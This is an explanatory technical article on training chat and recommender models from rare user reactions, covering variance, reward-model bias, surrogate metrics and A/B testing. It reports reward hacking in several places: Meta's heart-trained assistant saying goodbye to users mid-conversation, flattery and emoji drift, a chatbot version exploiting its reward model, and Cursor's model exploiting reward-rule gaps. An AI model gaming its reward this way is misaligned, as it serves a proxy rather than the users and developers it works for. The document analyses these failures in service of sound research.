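The average heart rate is 0.00114, so the variance of a single estimate is $\tfrac14\cdot 0.00114 - 0.00007^2 \approx 0.000285$. The noise in the average comes down to the size of the signal after

$$N = \frac{0.000285}{0.00007^2} \approx 58{,}000$$

interactions. Subtracting the mean reward as a baseline removes only about 0.1% of the variance.

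Now suppose the company knew the true heart rate of each answer, $m(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a]$, and used it as the reward in place of the heart itself. The expected gradient would be the same, because hearts average out to the true rate. The variance separates into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[(R-b)\,g\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big[(m-b)\,g\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[g^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s,a)\big].$$

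The first part comes from the policy's random choice of answer, and the second from the user, who may or may not tap after reading the same text. The baseline $b$ appears only in the first part, and in this example the second accounts for 99.9% of the total. Using the true rate as the reward removes the second part. Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellisation, after a theorem that replacing an estimate with its average, given the relevant information, never increases the variance.

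| Reward | Baseline | Variance | Interactions until signal equals noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart or no heart | None | 0.000285 | 58,162 |
| Heart or no heart | Mean | 0.000285 | 58,096 |
| True heart rate | None | 0.0000003 | 66 |
| True heart rate | Mean | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the baseline becomes useful again when each answer's reward is its true rate. It leaves a reward of +0.00014 for one answer and −0.00014 for the other. Multiplying these by +½ and −½ respectively gives 0.00007 in both cases, so a single sample gives the exact gradient.

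But the company doesn't know the true rates and has to estimate them from the same rare hearts. To measure the difference between 0.128% and 0.1% with a standard error as large as the difference, it needs about 29,000 interactions with each answer, or 58,000 in total. For two answers considered in isolation, a reward model therefore doesn't reduce the number of interactions needed for the first update.

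A reward model can reduce the number of user reactions needed in two ways. First, it can score new answers for thousands of updates, whereas REINFORCE needs new reactions after each update because the policy has changed. Second, it can combine evidence from different conversations. Each tenant gets a different letter, but if people in many conversations like a calm tone, all their hearts can count towards the prediction for this letter. Both benefits depend on the reward model being right about answers that no user has seen.

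Robotics researchers had tried the same substitution before language models were trained this way. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with PPO and gave the critic predicted rewards instead of the noisy ones the robots received. When the rewards had no noise, this made performance about 8% worse on average than the best alternative, because the predictions added errors and there was no noise to remove. With the strongest normally distributed noise, it improved performance by 176% on average.

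Rare rewards gave less consistent results. When Romoff and colleagues randomly set 60% to 80% of rewards to zero, the average change was between −5% and +4%, but it was +59% at 90% and +105% at 95%. They suspect the reward predictor performed poorly because zeros far outnumbered other values. Upsampling addresses that imbalance, but hearts are missing from 99.9% of messages, well beyond the range they tested.

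### Errors that more data does not average out

Suppose the reward model's score is the true rate plus an error, $\hat r(s,a) = m(s,a) + e(s,a)$. The expected gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r - b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[m] + \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[e].$$

Training the policy raises the reward model's average error along with the average rate of heart reactions. A baseline can't prevent this, because it doesn't change the expected gradient. The harm comes from errors that favour some answers to a message over others. An error that is the same for every answer is harmless, because the policy can't raise it by choosing a different answer.

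Suppose the 0.1% answer ends with a cheerful farewell and the reward model rates it at 0.14%. The error is only 0.04 percentage points, but it puts this answer ahead of the better one, which is rated at 0.128%. The expected gradient becomes $\tfrac14(0.00128 - 0.0014) = -0.00003$. With the mean score as a baseline, every sample gives this same value, so the noise is zero and every update makes the worse answer more likely.

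Raw hearts give a noisy gradient estimate that is right on average. In this example, the reward model's gradient is off by 0.0001, and the average over raw hearts has a standard error of that size after about 28,500 interactions. If the company can collect more than that for each update, raw hearts give the more accurate gradient. If the reward model had overrated the answer by only 0.01 points, matching its error would take about 456,000 interactions. Whether a reward model is worth having therefore depends on both its accuracy and the amount of feedback available.

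*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training on a reward model with training directly on user signals in live tests of a video recommender, where feedback is plentiful because every viewer watches for some length of time. The reward model raised watch time by 0.54% and video views by 0.51%, while direct signals raised them by 0.61% and 0.65%. Combining the two matched direct signals on views but raised watch time by only 0.12%. The gaps are small, and the test provides little evidence about hearts, which are far rarer.

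One cause of systematic error is that people react to some kinds of answer more readily than to others. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* gives the example of copying: users often copy a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a chatty reply however much they enjoy it. For hearts,

$$P(\text{heart}\mid x) = P(\text{likes it}\mid x)\cdot P(\text{taps}\mid \text{likes it}, x).$$

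If 90% of users like a plain explanation and 0.1% of those users tap the heart, it gets a heart from 0.09% of users. If 60% like an affectionate reply and 0.2% of those tap the heart, it gets one from 0.12%. A reward model that predicts hearts perfectly will score the affectionate reply higher, even though fewer users like it. Correcting for upsampling doesn't help, because it multiplies the odds of a heart by the same factor for both replies.

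The method proposed there, ImplicitRM, trains one predictor for liking and another for the tendency to react. It treats an answer without a reaction as a weighted mixture of three cases: the user liked it but didn't react, disliked it but would have reacted to a good answer, or disliked it and wouldn't have reacted even to a good one. The resulting training objective is provably unbiased if the weights are correct. Correct weights are hard to get because the log determines only the product of the two probabilities. Halving the estimate for liking and doubling the one for reacting would fit the logged reactions equally well. The experiments used datasets with known ratings and simulated which users reacted, so they don't show whether the method can separate liking from the tendency to react in real traffic. A company could get independent evidence by asking a random sample of users whether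 they liked an answer.

Han and colleagues found other errors of this kind in the heart model. It gave low scores to justified refusals because users seldom put hearts on them, and filtering the training data helped only slightly. It was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the team expected it to be useful mainly for tone.

### Training the assistant on hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the policy, Llama 3 70B, with separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts, each applied to its own set of prompts. The weights for helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. The weight for hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

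They did not use a standard policy gradient. Their optimiser, CRRAFT, comes from Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, and builds on best-of-N sampling. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, four in Meta's runs. In the original design, the program discards any that break a rule or have become much more probable than they were under the starting policy. It then picks the one with the highest score, $a^*$, and raises its probability:

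$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\;\sigma\big(r(s,a^*) - r(s,\bar a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\bar a$ is a reference answer to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The three losing answers do not directly affect the weights. Xu and colleagues also describe a policy-gradient optimiser that uses all the answers and subtracts their mean reward.

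The difference changes the effect of small scoring errors. If the policy writes the 0.128% answer and the 0.1% answer equally often, at least one of four samples will be the better answer 94% of the time. If the scorer ranks the two correctly, the program will then select the better one, however close their scores are. This avoids the slow learning that Razin and colleagues found when a reward model gives all the answers similar scores. But if a small error reverses the order, as in the farewell example, the program selects the worse answer 94% of the time.

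Meta assigned users at random to the three versions and recorded reactions to at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live heart rate | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change from baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
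| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is solid, with a p-value of about four in a billion. The 9.7% gain amounts to about 97 extra hearts per million prompts, with a p-value of 0.034. Han and colleagues calculated both p-values as if prompts were independent, but they randomised users, and some users probably give far more hearts than others. If this made the true variance more than about 17% higher than they assumed, the 9.7% gain would not be significant at the 5% level.

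The helpfulness scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into the probability that annotators prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

The aggressive version loses 0.25 on average. On this scale, if its answer scored that much lower than the baseline's, annotators would prefer it about 44% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure would be 48%. Han and colleagues report the losses as 16% and 4% of the score, but these percentages mean little because adding a constant to every score would change them without changing the preferences.

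The hearts mostly changed the assistant's tone. Its replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The aggressive version also began ending conversations that users hadn't finished. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Satisfied users who are about to leave tend to get a farewell and to tap a heart, so the two are correlated even if the farewell doesn't cause the heart. The reward model learned this correlation, so the policy could raise its score by saying goodbye at any time.

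Farewells can account for only a small part of the 28% increase in the heart rate. Even if each extra "bye" earned hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the heart rate. The rest must have come from other changes, most likely the friendlier tone. This makes the hack harder to detect from the heart rate, which would have been almost as high without it.

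Han and colleagues saw no repetitive farewells in the moderate version and classed it as free of visible reward hacking. But more than 60% of the increase in "bye" had already occurred at that weight, and both versions trained on hearts ended about half as many messages with a follow-up question as the baseline did. Such a reward would probably also discourage the question about the tenant's country. The team's practical remedy was a lower weight, and for future work they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a farewell would be rewarded only when the user is leaving. Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's character chatbots, decided that models of user signals were unsuitable for direct optimisation.

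### Adverts with thousands of viewers each

Meta can count how often an advert's text succeeds because thousands of people read the same advert, whereas each answer in its assistant normally has one reader. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) uses these counts to train AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text.

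Their data came from advertisers who had written several texts for the same advert, with the same picture, title and target audience. Each text had at least 2,000 views. The team paired texts from the same advert, marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to about 7 million pairs. A model trained to predict the click-through rate of single texts was worse at ranking similar texts. Pairing removes the effect of whatever the two texts have in common, such as an attractive picture, which would otherwise dominate the prediction. Other influences remain, because Meta's system shows versions that do well more often, and the two texts may have reached different kinds of viewers.

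The reward model ranked only about 57% of new pairs correctly, but some of its apparent mistakes were probably errors in the labels. If the true click-through rates of two texts are 3.1% and 3.3%, and each has 2,000 views, the better text will have the higher observed rate only about 64% of the time. Hearts are so rare on Meta's assistant that 2,000 views would yield about two, and a comparison based on them would be close to chance.

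A scorer with 57% accuracy can still be useful if its mistakes are unrelated to one another. If 1,000 pairs all depend on the same choice, such as whether to open with a question, the scorer will favour the better option in about 570 of them, give or take 16, so training will favour that option overall. But if the scorer repeats the same mistake, such as always overrating long texts, adding more adverts will only reinforce it. Pairwise accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of mistake.

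Jiang and colleagues used PPO to train a language model that writes adverts, and subtracted a penalty for length because the model otherwise drifted towards long texts. The reward model's score kept rising, but after some number of steps the adverts became repetitive or irrelevant. The team used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose an earlier version of the language model. The second reward model can reveal mistakes that the first made by chance, but it may share any that come from how people click.

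The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave 17,217 of them AdLlama and the other 17,632 a model trained to imitate selected examples. Advertisers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. After adjustment for each advertiser's previous results and other characteristics, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, an increase from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The p-value was 0.0296, and a 95% confidence interval for the relative increase ran from just under 1% to 13%.

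Better text may not explain all of this. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their text, though no more adverts, which gave Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from. The two models also differed in both training method and data, so the test shows that the combination worked but doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model. Clicks were also a substitute for purchases, which Jiang and colleagues say matter more to advertisers but were too rare to use.

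A chat company could in principle collect the same kind of data by showing one message to many people. In *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2023) proposed giving two groups of users dialogues that differ in a single message, comparing an outcome such as retention, and keeping the result as a training label only if it passes a statistical test. This is impractical for hearts because each label would take hundreds of thousands of users, as the experiment on the clarifying question would.

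## Feedback that arrives late or on the wrong message

A user who taps the thumbs-up under one message is often reacting to another. Nie and colleagues saw this in Meta's character chatbots and kept predicted reactions out of the reward for reinforcement learning. Return visits are even harder to use because they aren't tied to any particular message. Economists and recommender-system researchers have methods for learning from late outcomes, but these require either actions that a company can repeat or early signals that capture the whole effect, and both are rare in open-ended conversation.

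### Fifteen versions of a chatbot

The team built 15 versions of its model between January 2024 and April 2025. Seven came before the public launch, and Meta deployed the other eight to users. The main reward came from a Bradley–Terry model trained to predict which of two replies annotators would pick as more engaging. Annotators read the character's description and the conversation so far before choosing. Some judged logged conversations, while others chatted with the character themselves and chose a reply at every turn.

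Each version of the chatbot first learned to imitate high-scoring replies, then trained briefly on pairs of better and worse replies, and finally went through reinforcement learning. For the last stage, the team switched from an online version of direct preference optimisation, which learns from such pairs, to GRPO. In an A/B test, the switch raised engagement breadth, the share of days on which the average user engages with the chatbot, by 1.5%.

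Feedback from annotators worked well for faults visible in a single reply. Annotators marked and rewrote replies that broke character, and the share of replies violating a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But annotators can only guess whether a reply will lead the user to return the next day.

The labels also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of annotators' choices in that month's logged conversations, but only 56% to 58% in batches from the next three months. For choices made during live chats, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, no better than chance. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy on that batch.

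### Four ways to credit the wrong message

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. Only the predictions for continuing and for the thumbs-up were reliable enough to use, and the team used them only to help rank candidate replies for the imitation stage. The team gives four reasons for not using these models as the reward in reinforcement learning, and each describes an error in credit assignment.

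Users often save the thumbs-up for the final answer, so the predictor learned to score long answers above clarifying questions. Suppose 1,000 conversations that open with a question bring 5 thumbs-ups for the question and 50 for the answer that follows, while 1,000 that open with an answer bring 40 for that answer. Asking first is better, with 55 thumbs-ups to 40, but the predictor scores the question at 0.5% and the immediate answer at 4%. Crediting each message with every later thumbs-up would correct this ranking, but it would also credit every bad draft that came before a good one.

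Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases like "have a good night" are common. The farewell then gets credit for the whole conversation, as "bye" did in Meta's model of heart reactions. Predicting whether the user will continue creates the opposite error, because a letter that solves the tenant's problem may end the conversation and be counted as a failure. Ranking candidate responses by both predicted reactions and predicted continuation might cancel some of both errors.

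The ratio of positive to negative labels varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor of these labels can therefore do well by recognising the use without judging the reply. It can also rely on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns, which credits the latest message with a mood that earlier messages created.

How much harm these errors do depends on which replies the developer compares. Write the predictor's score for reply $y$ after history $h$ as

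$$\hat u(h,y) = b(h) + a(h,y),$$

where $b(h)$ depends only on the history. The kind of use and the user's earlier mood mostly affect $b(h)$. When GRPO compares several replies to the same history, subtracting the group mean removes $b(h)$ completely. These two errors return if a reply can change how the conversation looks to the predictor. For example, a flirtatious answer to a request for a picture may score as if it were romantic role-play.

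Late thumbs-ups make the predictor score answers higher than questions, and reactions to farewells make it score farewells higher than other replies. Both errors affect $a(h,y)$, so comparing replies to the same history doesn't remove them.

Comparing scores across histories reintroduces $b(h)$, even when the reward model is trained on annotators' choices. Nie and colleagues looked for difficult prompts by selecting those with the lowest average score. Longer conversations scored lower for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and role-play and romantic prompts were overrepresented in the selection by a factor of four. Selecting the prompts whose candidate replies varied most in score avoided this problem, because $b(h)$ is the same for every reply to a given prompt and so doesn't affect the variance.

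### The failure of version 12

Before a release, the team used the reward model to compare the new version's replies with the previous version's on the same prompts. The table shows the resulting win rates alongside the changes in engagement breadth and depth (use per active user) in the week-long A/B tests.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
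|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on prompts from user traffic and the lowest on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, its breadth hardly changed and its depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%). Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They also cite the failure as a reason for keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning, though their account doesn't establish how much those signals contributed to it.

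The team then capped the win rate at 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. It reports that later versions stayed within these limits, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded 65%. If the cap had applied to all eight versions, it would have blocked the one failure and two of the three versions with the largest gains in depth.

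The gap between the win rates fits the results better. It was 27 percentage points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But there is only one failure to explain, so many rules would fit. Across the eight versions, the correlation between the win rate on user traffic and the change in depth is about 0.1. Meta's heart score predicted live results far better, but none of the versions in that comparison had been trained to raise it.

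### Training only the last message

Training only the next reply in a fixed, logged history, as Nie and colleagues do, approximates the full policy gradient in two ways. In the notation of the policy gradient theorem that Sutton and colleagues proved, the gradient for whole conversations is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_h d^{\pi}(h)\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}(h,y),$$

where $d^{\pi}(h)$ measures how often the current model reaches history $h$, and $Q^{\pi}(h,y)$ is the average of all the reward that follows reply $y$. Training on the last message uses

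$$\sum_h D(h)\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid h)\,r(h,y),$$

where $D(h)$ is the share of history $h$ in the log and $r(h,y)$ is the score of the one reply.

Fresh prompts reduce the first error by bringing $D$ closer to $d^{\pi}$, which may be why they raised engagement depth in Meta's A/B test. They also raised breadth by 1.6%. But $r$ differs from $Q^{\pi}$ even when the log is fresh. The question about the tenant's country gets credit for the letter only if the annotators foresaw how useful it would be and the reward model learned this from their judgments.

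Old conversation histories can also influence a model's style. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so emojis could no longer raise the score directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers explain that language models imitate earlier turns and that training can amplify this tendency.

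Shared credit among tokens may also have contributed. If cheerful replies score well and usually contain emojis, the update makes both the words and the emojis more likely, even though the reward model's input excludes emojis. Repeating the experiment with emoji-free histories would help separate the two explanations. The team now also cleans the prompts, using a program that removes stock phrases such as "OMG" from both the imitation data and the reinforcement-learning prompts. This reduced repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%.

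### Predicting an outcome months away

A company can seldom delay a release decision for six months to see whether a new model keeps its users. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) summarise a workshop on this problem with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their standard case is using a seven-day A/B test to predict how a change will affect daily users six months later, and they note that a similar problem may arise with chatbots.

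One widely used answer is the surrogate index, from Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*. It combines two datasets. The experiment records which version each user got, $W$, and early signals $S$, such as first-week conversations. Older logs record the same early signals and the late outcome $Y$, such as being active six months later. Both include characteristics $X$ from before the experiment. The index is the late outcome that the logs predict for a user with given early signals:

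$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s,\ X=x,\ \text{logs}].$$

In a randomised experiment, the estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the groups:

$$\hat\tau = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid W=0].$$

Suppose that, in the logs, each extra conversation in a user's first week is associated with a 2-percentage-point higher chance of being active six months later. If the new version adds 0.1 conversations per user, the index predicts a gain of 0.2 percentage points.

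The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Users must get their version at random, or as good as randomly once $X$ is known. The relation between early signals and the late outcome must be the same in the logs and in the experiment. Finally, the early signals must carry the whole effect:

$$Y \perp W \mid S, X.$$

The method assumes that, among users with the same characteristics and early signals, knowing which version they had ($W$) doesn't help predict whether they stay ($Y$). The company can't test this assumption with the two datasets the method requires, because neither contains both $W$ and $Y$.

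Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on a Californian job-training programme whose long-term results they already knew. Outcomes from the first six quarters gave an estimate close to the measured effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index for 18-month revenue. After the first month, its estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice. Both examples use early versions of the outcome, such as employment to predict employment, whereas a heart reaction is a much less direct measure of whether someone will still use an assistant in six months.

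### When early signals mislead

A linear example separates two ways the prediction can fail. Let

$$Y = \alpha + \beta S + \delta W + U,$$

where $\beta$ is the true effect of the early signal, $\delta$ is any effect of the new version that bypasses it, and $U$ is everything else, such as how much free time the user has. If the experiment changes the early signal by $\Delta S$, the true long-term effect is $\beta\,\Delta S + \delta$. The logs give a slope

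$$b = \beta + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,U)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)},$$

so the index predicts $b\,\Delta S$ and its error is

$$(b-\beta)\,\Delta S - \delta.$$

People with more free time chat more in the first week and are also more likely to stay, which makes $b$ too large. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that such hidden influences lead the index to overestimate long-term effects. Meta's correlation between hearts and staying has the same weakness. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a variant of the method for cases with hidden influences.

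The index can also get the sign of the effect wrong, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. In the example, suppose only half of the 2-point slope is causal, and the new version gets its extra conversations through flattery that later puts people off, with $\delta = -0.3$ points. The index still predicts a gain of 0.2 points, but the true effect is $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$ points.

Such reversals seem to be rare in practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined experiments at Netflix, and Sigerson and colleagues report that release decisions made after two weeks matched those made after two months in 95% of cases. The workshop's participants also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the short-term effect on the metric of interest.

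But some of the reversals that Sigerson and colleagues describe took much longer than two months, and changes to content quality are one of the main cases where short-term and long-term effects differ. Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active on most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. Training a chatbot to earn more reactions also changes the quality of what people read, so these cases may be a better guide to its effects than the average Netflix test.

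Even when an effect doesn't change direction, it can grow over time. On social media, according to the workshop's participants, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size exponentially, it reaches only 15% of it after seven days. If chat users adjust as slowly, a week-long test like Meta's could miss most of a new chatbot's effect on retention.

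A permanent change also violates the assumption that early signals capture the whole effect, because users keep using the new version after the early measurements end. A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once a company tries to raise it. One participant gave the example of a platform where engagement after seven days had predicted engagement after 60. Sending everyone a notification every seventh day would raise the early number and break the relation. Training may optimize a language model for the early signal over thousands of steps, so a relation learned from older models offers limited protection against this failure.

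### Learning from podcast listeners

Recommender systems face similar delays, but they choose from a catalogue. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes how Spotify's podcast recommender originally picked the show a user was most likely to play immediately, and how the company then adapted it to longer-term goals. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method for maximising engagement with a show over the 60 days after a recommendation.

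Waiting for the full result would leave a new show without data for two months. The method instead updates a forecast as each day's listening arrives. If $Y_j$ is engagement on day $j$ and the reward $R$ is the total over 60 days, the forecast after $k$ days is

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_k] = \sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_j + \sum_{j=k+1}^{60}\mathbb{E}[Y_j\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_k].$$

Spotify has observed the first sum and estimates the second from complete records of older shows. The model tracks how uncertain each forecast is. To choose a recommendation, it draws a plausible value for every show from the current forecasts and picks the show with the highest, so a promising show with little data still gets some listeners. Unlike the surrogate index, this method doesn't require the first days to capture the whole effect, because data from later days correct the forecast.

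Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss, which is lower when the early days provide more information about the final total. If the early days provide none, the limit is the same as for ordinary delayed feedback. In an A/B test on Spotify, using these early signals brought a substantial benefit, and the approach is now a core part of Spotify's recommender.

A chat company would struggle to copy this. Spotify can connect a late outcome to one decision by observing whether a listener returns to the recommended show, but a tenant who opens the assistant the next day doesn't return to a particular message. Many listeners also receive the same show, so Spotify can average their results, while almost every long conversation is unique. Spotify's model also assumes that each listener receives one recommendation and that the outcome depends only on that choice. A regular user of an assistant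 has read hundreds of messages, and each affected what the user wrote next.

A company could forecast each user's activity over 60 days from the first few days. That would reduce the delay, but the forecast would reflect all the messages the user had read, and working out how much each one contributed would be just as hard.

### Rewards with no label

The bandit problem that Pike-Burke and colleagues study lacks even the link between a reward and a user. When the learner repeats one action for a long stretch, some rewards from the previous action arrive during the stretch, and some of the repeated action's own rewards arrive after it ends. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the expected delay is $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ rounds, this shifts the expected average over $n$ rounds by at most

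$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}{n}.$$

With an expected delay of 50 rounds and a stretch of 1,000 rounds, the shift is at most 0.05. The algorithm tries each action in turn, drops those that are clearly worse than the best, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. Some versions also discard the results from a period between phases, so that late rewards from earlier choices can arrive before the next phase begins.

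For $K$ actions over $T$ rounds, if the delays are bounded and not too long, the total loss compared with always choosing the best action is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{KT\log K} + K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau].$$

The first term is almost the same as it would be without delay, and the second doesn't grow with $T$. Delay and aggregation therefore matter less as the run gets longer, though it may take a very long run for their effect to become small. In one simulation with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 and widely varying delays that averaged 50 rounds, the version that relies on the variance of the delay took nearly 250,000 rounds to drop the worse action.

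The theorem needs a fixed list of actions, each with the same average reward whenever the learner chooses it. Messages don't satisfy this. A calm draft is worth more after the tenant has complained about an aggressive one, and she won't read the same draft often enough for the company to measure its average reward. The theorem also assumes that rewards add up, but a single return visit may depend on several messages together.

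The assumptions fit better if an action is a whole model version that runs for weeks. Even then, running two versions at once on separate groups of users works better. As long as every user stays with their assigned version, the company can tell which version each late reward belongs to, and it doesn't need to wait for rewards from earlier versions to stop arriving.

### One number for a whole model

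How many users an A/B test needs depends on the metric. Breadth is easy to measure because every user either engages on a given day or doesn't. For version 13 of Meta's chatbot, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in breadth ran from 1.6% to 2.7%. Reactions to individual messages are much rarer, so measuring a change in them takes more users.

Suppose 0.1% of prompts earn a reaction and a new version raises this to 0.101%, a relative gain of 1%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a two-sided test at the 5% level. In their proposal to turn A/B results into training labels, *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback*, Han and colleagues give the standard sample-size formula. For equal groups with nearly equal rates, it simplifies to

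$$n \approx \frac{2p(1-p)\,(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $p$ is the reaction rate, $\delta$ is the absolute difference, and the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Their sum squared is about 7.85, so

$$n \approx \frac{2\times 0.001\times 0.999\times 7.85}{(0.00001)^2} \approx 157{,}000{,}000$$

prompts in each group. The number falls with the square of the gain, so a 10% improvement takes about 1.6 million. With a million prompts per group, the minimum that Meta used to test its heart-trained assistants, a company can reliably detect only gains of about 12.5% or more.

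Like the p-values from Meta's heart test, this figure assumes that prompts are independent. If each user contributes $m$ prompts and the correlation between reactions from the same user is $\rho$, the required number of prompts is multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 20 prompts per user and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 306 million prompts. We also learn little from the result about people who rarely visit, because a short test includes a disproportionate share of heavy users.

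The test measures only the gain from the version as a whole, however many prompts it covers. Version 10 of Meta's chatbot could send pictures without being asked, and Nie and colleagues consider this the main reason for its 2.1% gain in breadth. But the version included other improvements, and the comparison with version 9 can't separate their effects. It also can't show whether better openings, fewer refusals or warmer farewells brought people back. Eight such comparisons in about eight months are enough to choose between finished models, but not to guide the thousands of updates that produce each one.

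Testing several changes at once can separate some of their effects. A company can switch features such as image generation on and off independently for each user and estimate all their average effects from the same traffic. Changes to training are more expensive to test because each combination needs its own trained model. Estimating the separate effects of ten changes takes at least 11 models, even if the changes don't influence one another. The company would then know roughly how much each change contributed to the gain, but still not how much any particular message did.

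## Training directly on live user behaviour

Cursor gets reactions to individual pieces of code, some within seconds and others within about an hour, so it can reward particular outputs instead of whole model versions. It updates its models from these reactions several times a day. Frequent feedback removes much of the noise that makes hearts hard to learn from, but each user still sees only one output, so Cursor can't see how the same user would have reacted to a different one. Its coding model also learned to exploit two of the gaps in its reward rules.

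### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Cursor Tab is a code-completion model that predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day and explains how Cursor trained it on accepted and rejected suggestions.

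The reward has to teach the model when to show nothing as well as what to suggest. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so it pays to show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The 0.25 may look like a baseline, but a baseline has the same value for every action. This deduction applies only when the model shows something, so it changes what the model learns.

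Almost every suggestion gets a label within seconds. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer reads a suggestion for 12 seconds and then accepts it, the label is wrong, but doing nothing is still much better evidence of rejection here than a missing heart is in a chat.

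Suppose programmers accept one suggestion 32% of the time and another 25%, the same relative gap as between the two answers with heart rates of 0.128% and 0.1%. With the mean reward as a baseline, the noise shrinks to the size of the signal after about 165 interactions, compared with 58,000 for the hearts. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a new version of Tab and collect data for the next update. Tab receives about 33 million requests in two hours, though not all of them lead to a suggestion.

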